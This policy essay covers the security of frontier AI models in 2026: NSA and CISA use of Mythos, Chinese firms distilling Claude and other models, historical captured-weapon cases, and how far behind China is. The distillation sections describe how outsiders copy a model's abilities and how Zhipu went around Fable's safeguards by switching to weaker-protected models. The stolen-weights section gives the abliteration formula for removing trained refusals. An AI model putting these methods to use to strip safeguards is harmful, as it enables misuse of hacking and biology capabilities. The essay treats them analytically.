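The NSA had access to Mythos Preview by April 2026, while the Pentagon was officially treating its maker as a supply-chain risk. Two sources told Axios that the agency was using the model, and another said its use was spreading through the intelligence agencies (Katz, *NSA Taps Anthropic AI Amid War Dept Risk Warning*, 2026). It wasn't yet clear how the NSA was using it, though other organisations with access mostly scanned their own systems for weaknesses. NSA analysts tried the model in a closed environment and were impressed, according to Infostart's *Lecsapott a veszélyesnek ítélt AI az amerikai kormányzati rendszer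 gyenge pontjaira* (2026).

Senator Mark Warner told a hearing on June 11 that, according to NSA head General Joshua Rudd, Mythos had needed only hours to break into "almost all" of the government's classified systems. An unnamed official gave the Associated Press a milder account, saying Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours but hadn't necessarily been able to exploit them in that time (WSOC-TV, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). Warner's remark spread online as news of a real intrusion, and reporters had to explain that it described an authorised exercise (IBTimes UK, *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*).

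The milder version is more believable because it comes from someone describing the test rather than a senator relaying a briefing. Neither man said how much access the testers started with, and an outsider would first have to get onto an isolated network. But even the milder version weakens the case that classified networks are a safe place to keep a model. It is also a good argument for letting the NSA use a model, since the flaws existed whether or not the agency looked for them.

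The June export controls interrupted this work. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, as DiMolfetta reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). Since Anthropic can't switch off a model on an isolated network, those units were probably using Mythos 5 on servers that the company controlled. If so, they could use it without holding a copy that a spy could steal, but an order from another part of the government could cut off their access.

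By July the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, was using Mythos to look for flaws in government code that might let in foreign spies. Infostart reports that, according to two sources, it had already found many, but CISA hasn't disclosed how much code it checked or how serious the flaws were. Hosted access may well be enough for unclassified code like this. But an agency can't send secret code to a company's ordinary servers, so it needs a model on its own systems.

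Putting a model's weights on a government network creates another copy that could be stolen, even if the model makes the network more secure. Suppose a classified network has a 3 per cent annual chance of a breach that would expose everything on it, and a strong model helps the agency cut this to 1 per cent. Putting the weights there still adds a 1 per cent annual chance of their theft. But everything else on the network, including war plans and the names of informants, becomes a third as likely to be stolen. A government could reasonably accept that trade, even though the developer, whose main concern is its weights, might not.

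Governments also have to fix the flaws that AI finds. In October 2026 the FBI, the NSA and CISA told organisations to patch two critical flaws that AI had helped to find in PHP, a programming language that about 70 per cent of websites use. In mid-November the NSA's classified network went down, and the director of national intelligence blamed the rush to patch, according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. The NSA attributed the outage to routine maintenance. CISA, which is supposed to help the rest of the government keep up with such fixes, has lost many of its staff to job cuts. A model that finds flaws faster than agencies can fix them makes those agencies only somewhat safer.

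The NSA breaks into foreign systems, which gives it another reason to leave some flaws open. A flaw in software that both America and its rivals use is more useful to the agency's hackers if nobody fixes it. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* reported in June that the agency was using the model for offence as well. The government has a formal process for deciding which flaws to disclose, but its decisions are mostly secret, so outsiders can't tell how many of the flaws Mythos found were reported to people who could fix them.

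A head start matters a great deal for this kind of defence. According to Semafor, the best open models, which anyone can download, are less than a year behind the leading ones. An agency that gets a strong model early therefore has perhaps several months to find its own weaknesses before attackers have something similar. If a developer refused to deal with the government at all, agencies would lose that time unless another company had an equally good model. Anthropic's two usage limits, on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, don't have this effect because they don't prevent the government from searching its own code for flaws.

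## Whether using a technology gives it away

A rival can sometimes learn enough to copy a technology by using the product as a customer or by taking apart a weapon fired at it, without a spy or a break-in. Even a developer with perfect security would lose something this way. How much the home government's use adds to the loss depends on what it uses and where. A chatbot on a classified network reveals much less to a rival than a drone that crashes where the rival can recover it.

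### How distillation works

AI companies often distil their own models to make smaller versions that are cheaper to run. A rival that distils somebody else's model follows the same steps. It picks the abilities it wants, such as writing software, and prepares many tasks that require them. It sends these to the stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers. It checks the answers, for example by running the code, and throws out the bad ones. Then it trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the answers it kept.

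The student learns by predicting each answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training adjusts the student's weights to make this number smaller:

L = −Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the question, yₜ is the teacher's t-th token, and q is the probability the student assigns to that token, given the question and the earlier tokens. The Σ sums over the whole answer. A token adds 2.3 to the total if the student gave it a 10 per cent chance, and 0.5 if the student gave it 60 per cent. After training on enough answers, the student tends to write what the teacher would have written, even on questions that nobody asked the teacher.

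A model's owner can do this more efficiently than an outsider. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, the Google researchers who popularised the method in 2015, trained the student on the probability the teacher gave to every possible answer. An outsider usually sees only the words the teacher produces, so its student needs more answers to learn the same amount.

A model trained on another model's answers can learn much more when those answers include the reasoning. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested this on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model that anyone can download. On school maths problems, it scored under 1 per cent before training, about 3 per cent after training on questions and final answers alone, and between 52 and 55 per cent after training on reasoning from Gemini, Claude or GPT models. The gain from reasoning was smaller on harder competition problems, where it scored 11 per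 cent after training on final answers alone and between 12 and 16 per cent after training on reasoning.

The starting scores are so low that the untrained model was probably failing to format its answers as expected, and learning to do so may account for some of the gain. The poor results on harder problems suggest that such a small student couldn't make much use of the teacher's reasoning, but the companies accused of distilling Claude train far larger students.

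*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) proposes that much of the benefit of distillation comes from the student model learning how to organise a solution into steps, using knowledge it already has. The teacher's solution may be worth imitating even when an arithmetic slip makes the answer wrong. If this is right, distillation transfers habits of reasoning well but facts badly, because the student learns only the facts that happen to appear in the teacher's answers. A rival would then gain most from distillation if its own model already knew a lot.

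Anthropic's experiments support the same conclusion. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that a distilled model can get better at dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the copied answers contain little about either. The original model's safeguards don't carry over, because a distiller has no reason to train its model on refusals.

The student can also learn from the teacher's judgement. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against criteria. A developer can use such grades in reinforcement learning, where a model tries a task many times and training makes the responses that earned good grades more likely.

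### The accusations against Chinese companies

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies wrote that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges with versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They called distillation the core of the companies' strategy. They also called the well-known $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek's training cost misleading because it leaves out the value of the distilled data.

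The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that knowing about the campaigns is different from directing them.

Some details in the advisory look careless. The agencies wrote that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models to train its R1 and V3 models. Their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, long after R1. DeepSeek may have used them for a later version of V3, but then the advisory's dates are wrong. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away for anyone to download and build on. These mistakes don't undermine the main accusation, but they make the advisory unreliable about which models were used to train which others.

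Two days later Anthropic published its own figures. Most were much larger than those it had given in February, when it attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The daily averages below are calculated from the totals.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
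| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic had measured, and peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. In a June 10 letter to two senators, Anthropic had counted 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Unless Anthropic later found older traffic it had missed, most of the 151 million exchanges came after June 5.

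These figures count exchanges and don't measure how much a rival learned. Most of Zhipu's exchanges had Claude tidy up reasoning that Zhipu had already collected. But Anthropic says its own research produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns used, so a much smaller campaign could still matter. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject. Distillation lets competitors undercut its prices, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, as NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* notes.

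Distillers can start on a new model almost at once. Anthropic reported in February that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The three agencies wrote that Moonshot had used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which came out on July 16. Because of the June export controls, Fable had been on public sale for less than three weeks by then. However, Anthropic named only its Opus models in its account of Moonshot's campaign.

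### How China and the companies replied

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web. Moonshot declined to comment on Anthropic's figures, and NDTV Profit got no response from DeepSeek or Xiaomi outside business hours. Alibaba did not immediately respond, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

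In *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce said the accusations had no basis in fact or law. It called distillation a neutral technique that developers use worldwide, and said American companies' own reports disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models. It described the regional restrictions in American user agreements as unfair terms, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies on this pretext. An embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

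China's Ministry of Commerce had made a different argument in July, after American officials accused Moonshot of distilling models to build Kimi K3. It said that Chinese models came out at almost the same time as the leading American ones and that some were already ahead in certain abilities. This shows that Chinese companies do more than wait for an American model and copy it. But a company can distil an earlier American model while building its own, so close release dates don't rule out distillation. Georgetown University's research centre CSET remarked, in its note on *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries.

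The ministry's best point is that American companies distil Chinese models too. The comparison is incomplete, though, because Chinese developers publish many of their models for anyone to use, whereas Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. The ministry also called the regional restrictions unfair, which implied that Chinese companies should have had access. That is an argument about who may buy the product, and the ministry didn't discuss the evidence about the fraudulent accounts.

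### Why government access hardly affects distillation

The distillers used the same commercial services as ordinary customers, even though Anthropic had already barred all customers in China. Anthropic says every campaign it found after February targeted models on general sale, and that it has seen no attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. Even if Anthropic had refused to supply the Pentagon from the start, the companies in the table could have asked Claude the same questions.

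A stolen government login would be a poor tool for a large campaign. A spy who sent one question every ten seconds, day and night, would need about 48 years to match Alibaba's 151 million exchanges. On an isolated network, the spy would also have to smuggle the answers out. A small campaign is more feasible. At the same rate, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek would take about 17 days, though someone would presumably notice a login in constant use.

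Government access matters more to the risk of theft when a model is on limited release, because a rival that can't buy access has to use somebody else's login. If the developer hosts the model, it can at least watch for suspicious traffic.

A developer can also make distillation harder without cutting off any legitimate customer. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's newest model, before releasing its own GLM 5.3 model. Zhipu gave up when Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and its employees switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they judged the safeguards weaker. One developer's safeguards therefore can't stop a rival from distilling another leading American model that is weakly protected.

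Anthropic has also made Claude summarise its reasoning instead of showing it in full. *The Distillation Game* suggests that this will help only partly, since student models learned less from summaries than from full reasoning but still learned something.

The three agencies recommend that companies check identities more strictly and share more information with each other. They also want companies to quietly give suspected distillers worse answers, for example by limiting how deeply the model reasons or switching them to a weaker model, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*. The Next Web objects that a customer suspected by mistake would have no way of knowing. The recommendation is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's argument in court that Anthropic might secretly change how Claude behaved, because one of the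 three agencies is the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon.

Using a hosted model can also give away the user's secrets. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, so their data ended up on an American company's servers. One customer, probably connected to the Chinese army, had asked Moonshot's model to analyse surveillance footage of a single person. Another was handling data from an agency linked to Russia's defence ministry, and the requests contained working credentials for a government database.

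A government can avoid that danger by running a model on its own machines. But it then holds another copy of the weights, and losing those would be worse than losing a set of answers.

### Weapons that the enemy picked up

Armed forces sometimes lose their equipment, and other countries can then study it. The Soviet copy of the American B-29 bomber is the best-known example. The B-29 was the most advanced bomber of the Second World War, and the United States had refused Stalin's requests for some. In 1944 three B-29s made emergency landings near Vladivostok after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews and kept the aircraft.

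In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29 within two years. Tupolev's engineers took one aircraft apart piece by piece, flew another and kept the third intact for reference. Their copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, 23 months after the order, and entered service in 1949.

Copying the B-29 was hard even with a complete aircraft to work from. Soviet mills rolled aluminium in metric thicknesses, so the engineers had to recalculate the structure to keep the weight down. They fitted Soviet engines and guns, and hundreds of factories had to learn to make unfamiliar parts. By the time the Tu-4 entered service, the American air force had a larger bomber and was testing a jet. The Tu-4 could still reach American cities on a one-way flight, and in 1951 one dropped a Soviet atomic bomb in a test.

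If Boeing had refused to sell the B-29 to the US government, none would have landed near Vladivostok, but the United States would also have had no bomber able to reach Japan from its Pacific island bases. Few people would say the country should have kept the aircraft at home to protect the design.

The Soviet Union obtained the Sidewinder, a heat-seeking American missile, through an American ally. The United States had supplied the missiles to Taiwan, whose pilots first fired them in combat against Chinese fighters on September 24, 1958. According to the usual story, one missile lodged in a Chinese MiG-17 without exploding, and the pilot flew home with it. In other accounts, the Chinese recovered a missile from the ground.

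China passed the missile to the Soviet Union after some delay. Gennady Sokolovsky, a Soviet missile engineer, later compared studying it to taking a university course in missile design. The Soviet copy, the K-13, was in service by about 1961, less than three years after the battle. The Sidewinder was small and fairly simple, which helps explain why copying it took less time than getting the Tu-4 into service.

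In 1967 three men in West Germany also stole a Sidewinder from an air base, drove it away in a car and sent it to Moscow by air freight. Keeping the missile out of combat would not have prevented that theft, but better security at the base might have.

### Hacking tools that the target kept

Software is easier to copy than an aircraft. To break into a computer, a hacker often has to send it a tool or at least a pattern of network traffic, and a target that is watching can record either. The NSA seems to have lost hacking tools to China this way.

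In 2019 the security firm Symantec reported that a group it called Buckeye, which American prosecutors and other researchers have linked to China, had used a version of the NSA's DoublePulsar tool in March 2016. DoublePulsar is a hidden way into a computer that lets an attacker install more software. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's version in April 2017, at least 13 months after Buckeye began using its own.

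Buckeye used a different program from the NSA's to deliver DoublePulsar. Symantec thought the most likely explanation was that Buckeye had recorded an NSA attack and rebuilt the tool from the traffic. It considered a break-in at an NSA server or help from an insider possible but less likely. Outsiders don't know when Buckeye got its material, so they can't say how long the rebuilding took.

In 2021 Check Point, an Israeli security firm, reported a second case, in which another Chinese group, APT31, had copied an NSA tool that gives an intruder full control of a Windows computer. The original dated from 2013. Check Point thought the group made its copy in 2014 and used it from 2015 until Microsoft fixed the underlying flaw in March 2017. The group had apparently obtained the NSA's actual files, perhaps during an American attack on a Chinese target, during an attack on a third party's network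 that the Chinese were watching, or from the NSA's attack servers.

In both cases, the firms inferred the theft from similarities in the code and couldn't prove how it happened. If the tools were stolen because the NSA used them, giving fewer employees access wouldn't have helped. The agency could have protected the tools only by using them less or restricting them to targets that were unlikely to notice.

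Using a model to write cyberattacks can give away the attacks without exposing the model. If the NSA uses Mythos against foreign systems, as Semafor reported in June, a target might capture an attack that Mythos wrote and use it against someone else. Mythos itself would remain on a distant server. The target would also have very little material for distillation, since it would have only one output, without the prompt or reasoning behind it.

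### Models in data centres and models on drones

The military has mostly used Claude in this remote way. When American forces captured Maduro in January 2026, Claude, if it was used, presumably ran on classified servers. The Venezuelans could see what the soldiers did, but they had no copy of the model to recover. An army that uses AI to sort intelligence or plan operations runs the risk of theft that comes with any classified network, and fighting adds little to that risk.

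A drone that has to recognise its target can't always rely on a distant server, because the enemy may jam its radio link. Some drones therefore carry an AI model on board. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described the Russian V2U, a drone of this kind that searches for targets on its own. Its computer was a Chinese-made unit built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial module for running AI.

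Such a computer can't hold a frontier model. The largest Orin modules have 64 gigabytes of memory, and a two-terabyte model is about 30 times that size. The models on small drones do narrower jobs, such as finding vehicles in a camera image. Ships and large vehicles have room for more computing hardware, so capture could become a bigger danger if militaries start putting general-purpose models on them.

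Losing even a small model can do damage. Tupolev needed two years to fly a copy of the B-29 because he had to manufacture every part, but someone who extracts a model's weights can copy the file in seconds. They can then test decoys and camouflage against the model until they find some that fool it, which would be useful even to a rival whose own models are just as good.

Hackers can sometimes get similar information without capturing anything. Anthropic reported that a group it links to Russian espionage stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system. The group, which used AI throughout its operations, worked out the product's design, parts and suppliers in several days. It also learned about a product the maker had not announced.

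Engineers can encrypt the weights of a model on a drone and keep the key in a tamper-resistant chip. They can also set the computer to run only software that the manufacturer has signed. In a more cautious design, the crew loads the key just before launch, and the drone keeps it only in memory. That memory is erased when the power fails or a sensor detects someone opening the case, so a captor would recover the encrypted weights without the key.

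A captor may not need the weights if the drone still works. The captor can show pictures to the camera, record how the drone responds, and train another model on the results. This is distillation again, using a captured drone instead of a customer account. Encrypting the weights doesn't prevent it, so the drone has to lock itself or erase the key once it is lost. This is difficult because a drone that wipes itself whenever it loses radio contact would be useless against an enemy who jams radios.

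A skilled captor also has plenty of time. The chip must decrypt the weights to use them, and a laboratory can try to recover the weights or the decryption key by measuring the chip's power use or electrical signals. Iran obtained an American RQ-170 stealth drone, largely intact, in December 2011. Within three years Iran said it had flown a copy, and in 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that Israel said was based on the RQ-170. Outsiders don't know how much of the original's electronics or software Iran was able to read.

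The Pentagon has required weapons programmes since 1999 to consider this kind of protection, which it calls anti-tamper. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found in 2004 that programme managers struggled with it and that it raised costs and caused delays, especially when they tried to add it to an existing design. The cost is harder to justify for cheap drones, which armies expect to lose by the thousand.

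An army can limit what the enemy learns from captured drones by putting as little on board as possible. It can use a large model in a data centre to train a small one for a single task, so that the enemy recovers only the small one. It can also assume that the enemy will study every captured model, and so replace its models regularly, as armies change their codes after losing a codebook. Replacing them works only if the army can retrain the model and update the drones faster than the enemy can find ways to fool them.

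## What a thief gains

The argument that withholding a technology weakens only the home side assumes that a thief can use what it steals. Andrea and Mauro Gilli, who study military technology, think this is often untrue of modern weapons. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), they argued that weapons have become so complex that China cannot match America's by spying.

### Why stolen plans don't make a fighter

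Scholars of international relations had generally assumed that a rising country could catch up fairly easily by taking the leader's research for free. In an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, the Gillis argue that this no longer works, partly because a country that copies technology now needs a very advanced industrial base of its own. Much of the know-how is also tacit and spread among many people, who learn it by doing the work and never write it down.

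Stolen designs may be out of date or omit how to make a material. Small mistakes, such as an impurity in a turbine blade or a cooling hole of slightly the wrong width, can then be fatal. The former defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen," a line the Gillis quoted in War on the Rocks.

Their evidence came from two rising powers, Imperial Germany and China. Britain's *Dreadnought* of 1906 made older battleships obsolete, and Germany had a comparable ship about three years later. China had far more help with its J-20 stealth fighter, including foreign investment, trade and spying on a huge scale. It had worked on the right kind of jet engine since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on engines in a decade. Yet in 2019 its most advanced engines were still exploding in ground tests, and its engineers didn't know why.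 The Soviet Union copied the B-29 and the Sidewinder quickly, which fits this account because both were much simpler than a stealth fighter.

The political scientist Robert Farley objected to the comparison in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019). He argued that the *Dreadnought*'s designers had mostly recombined existing technology, and that precision-guided weapons, which China has mastered, would be a fairer test. He also pointed out that governments sign treaties against the spread of weapons because technical difficulty doesn't stop it. The Gillis replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that stealth had spread slowly, and that even a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter.

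China has since made progress on the engine. In 2026 the J-20 is entering service with the Chinese-made WS-15, which on paper is more powerful than the engine of the American F-22, according to 19FortyFive's *The J-20 Stealth Fighter Spent Years Flying On Borrowed Engines*. Its reliability is still unproven. An analyst at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, wrote that observers generally underestimate how fast China's military is changing. But the Gillis argued that catching up takes a long time, not that it is impossible. The F-22 entered service in 2005, so China needed about two more decades to field an engine in the same class as the F-22's, despite its spying.

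### A stolen model works without its makers

A thief who steals a fighter jet's plans still has to build the jet, whereas a model's weights are the finished product. Outsiders need little help to run them, as CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, showed in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI's staff downloaded the weights of this Chinese open-weight model, which are available to anyone, and ran it on their own cloud servers. They reproduced the developer's scores on two benchmarks.

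They did use the developer's recommended settings and a prompt; without the prompt, the maths scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. Moonshot's page for Kimi K3 recommends three programs for running the model, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A thief who took Claude's weights wouldn't find public instructions like these, and would have to steal Anthropic's equivalent or write its own. A company that already runs large models could probably write them in weeks, though this is a guess.

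The thief can also get rid of the safeguards. Some of them are separate programs that screen a hosted model's questions and answers, and a thief who takes only the weights leaves those behind. The refusals that the developer trained into the model come with the weights, but the thief can remove them. One method, called abliteration, compares the model's internal numbers when it reads harmful requests with those when it reads harmless ones. The average difference gives a direction, r, associated with refusing. The thief then removes that direction from the model's internal state, h:

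h′ = h − (h · r) r

Here r has length one, and h · r is the amount of that direction in h. After this change, the model refuses much less often and otherwise works much as before. CAISI therefore treats its tests of GLM-5.2's refusals as a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse the model.

Tacit knowledge matters much more when the thief wants to build the next model. Moonshot says Kimi K3 turns computing power into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* reports that Moonshot credits changes to the architecture together with better training and data recipes. A thief who stole K2 would have had none of these improvements. Even with K3's weights, the thief could work out the architecture but not the recipes or which experiments had failed.

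Still, stolen weights are a better starting point than stolen aircraft plans. The thief can continue training the model from where its makers stopped. It can also distil the model without the developer closing its accounts, and can see the probability of every possible token, not just the text the model produces. It can even use the model to write code for a successor. The Gillis' argument therefore applies only partly to AI. A thief with the weights alone can't easily keep up with the developer, but it has a working model to build on.

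Hiring people is a more direct way to obtain tacit knowledge. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research that followed 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions. Leading Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much, and their researchers have less computing power to try out ideas.

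### The computers to run it

A two-terabyte model needs at least 12 of Nvidia's B200 chips to run, since each holds about 180 gigabytes. In practice it probably needs 16, because the chips must also store conversations in progress. That is two ordinary AI servers, which any major intelligence service could obtain.

If those 16 chips produce 10,000 tokens a second and each user needs 100,000 tokens a day, a hacking unit of 1,000 people would use only about an eighth of the chips' capacity. Two million users, as many as the Pentagon's AI platform has in a week, would need about 3,700 chips. A hundred million users would need about 185,000, and several times as many at busy hours. These assumptions are invented, but under any such assumptions the number of chips needed rises in proportion to the number of users.

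Chinese companies are already short of chips for their own models. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions soon after it released Kimi K3. Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind said a small lab may be able to make a frontier model "even if it can't afford to serve one", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, thinks the chip shortage partly explains why Chinese companies give their models away. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues that the extra power can't make up for its lack of advanced chips and memory.

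The hardware analyst Dylan Patel has pointed out that Chinese companies can rent chips abroad. That works well for a company's own model, but a spy agency would presumably hesitate to put stolen weights on rented foreign computers, where somebody might recognise them.

The shortage of chips would therefore stop a thief from providing a stolen model to a whole country, but not from using it for espionage or cyberattacks, the uses that worry American officials most.

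### How quickly a stolen model goes out of date

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a stolen model soon falls behind its maker's newer ones. What matters more to the thief is how long the stolen model stays ahead of anything it could have built itself. A rough estimate of this head start, in months, is

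H = G − A − D

where G is how far the rival's own models trail, A is the stolen model's age when the thief gets it, and D is the time needed to get it running. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average from 2023 to the end of 2025. If a thief takes a model on the day of its release and needs a month to set it up, its head start is six months. If it takes the same model four months later, it gets two.

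The gap varied widely around that average, from four to 14 months. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and it scored about 147 on Epoch AI's list. The model that DeepSeek released that December scored about 145. The o3 weights carried to Los Alamos in a briefcase could therefore still have been worth stealing at the end of the year, although OpenAI had replaced the model in August.

Progress may also have sped up. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that, since January, open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points. Eight points in four months would be a rate of 24 a year, well above the longer-term trend.

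Two kinds of theft give the rival more than the formula suggests. If the thief gets a model before its release, A is negative and the head start grows. If a spy stays inside the developer's network, he can take each new model as the developer finishes it, so it hardly matters that the older ones go out of date. Some gains also last after a stolen model is out of date. If a rival uses stolen weights for three months to find flaws in American software, those flaws remain useful until somebody fixes them.

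### How far behind China is

In the first half of 2026, most independent measurements put Chinese models four to eight months behind the leading American ones. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 trailed by about eight months. In June, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 roughly matched the overall ability of a model OpenAI had released six months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) looked only at hacking and found that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (Import AI, 2026).

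Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, and many people concluded that China had closed the AI gap with the United States. Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) the next day. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, more cautiously put the gap at perhaps three to five months. On one widely used index, only Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than K3.

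A week later, the British and American governments published a less flattering assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The testers asked K3 to build attacks using 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. K3 never became able to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated break-in to a company's network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it finished the whole attack once in ten attempts.

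These results are compatible with K3's high ranking because the size of the gap depends heavily on the test, as CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with Mythos Preview shows. The comparison also gives a rough idea of what a Chinese developer would have gained by stealing Mythos in June.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 92.9 | 1.5 |
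| Science olympiad problems (FrontierScience) | 74.5 | 83.0 | 8.5 |
| Fixing faults in public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 89.6 | 14.3 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 80.1 | 38.4 |
| Building attacks from known flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 57.2 | 35.8 |

A test can't show much difference between two models that both get nearly everything right. PortBench is harder, and CAISI keeps its questions private, so a developer can't have trained a model on them. Mythos Preview scored nearly twice as high as the other model on it, and well over twice as high at building attacks. A thief would have gained little at answering science questions and a great deal at hacking, which needs the fewest chips.

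Later claims of near-parity have the same problem. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3 per cent after DeepSeek scored 81.1 on a general benchmark and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). DeepSeek's model fell 18.9 points short of a perfect score and Anthropic's fell 16.6 short, so DeepSeek's shortfall was about 14 per cent larger. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also describes the gap as almost completely closed, but warns that people increasingly question how reliable benchmarks are.

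By late November the gap seemed to be growing again. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that it could widen to nine months, from between three and six. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the index on which K3 had done well in July, and Moonshot's newer K3.1 Pro scored 47.

### How much of it is copying

The NSA, CISA and the FBI say that Moonshot trained K3 on significant amounts of data from Fable 5. Lambert thinks distillation contributed relatively little, if anything. He has met members of the Kimi team and was impressed by them, which may bias his view, but other researchers agree with him. Michiel Bakker of MIT and Google DeepMind wrote that K3's results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone".

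Both sides could be right. Distillation can supply training examples, but a developer still has to design an architecture and keep thousands of chips working together. Moonshot had only about 300 employees and, because it was short of chips, developed its own software to get more out of the ones it had.

Some of what looks like copying is also just the normal use of published research. Lambert traces one of K3's main components to research that academics published in late 2024 and that other developers, including American ones, have used in related forms. No security measure at Anthropic or OpenAI would have kept that idea from Moonshot. Lambert also thinks that catching up costs less than going first, since a follower already knows which approaches work.

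The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 may be weak at hacking because it was distilled from other models. American developers guard that ability closely, so a company distilling their public models would find little of it to copy. Zhipu's failure to extract Fable's hacking skills fits this explanation. But K3 might also be weak because Moonshot used its limited computing power on office work and ordinary programming, which customers pay for.

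Ahmed attributes the widening gap partly to a crackdown on distillation, which would mean that copying had been helping Chinese companies a good deal. But the United States was also making it harder for them to rent chips, and Anthropic had just released a new model. Nobody can yet separate these effects. The evidence shows that Chinese companies do more than copy, but Tarun Chhabra's estimate that distillation cuts the American lead by nine to 12 months has not been confirmed or refuted.

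If Chinese companies can get within several months of the frontier mostly through their own work, stealing a model's weights would only give China the technology several months sooner. In that case, the prediction that China will steal American models matters less than Karp's simpler prediction that it will build its own.

### The complaint about unequal limits

Emil Michael complained that China would strip the guardrails from a stolen Claude while American forces had to follow Anthropic's terms. No other senior official seems to have made this complaint so directly in public. Cameron Stanley warned of "unilateral disarmament", but he was talking about slowing AI development, not about limits on what the military may do with a model.

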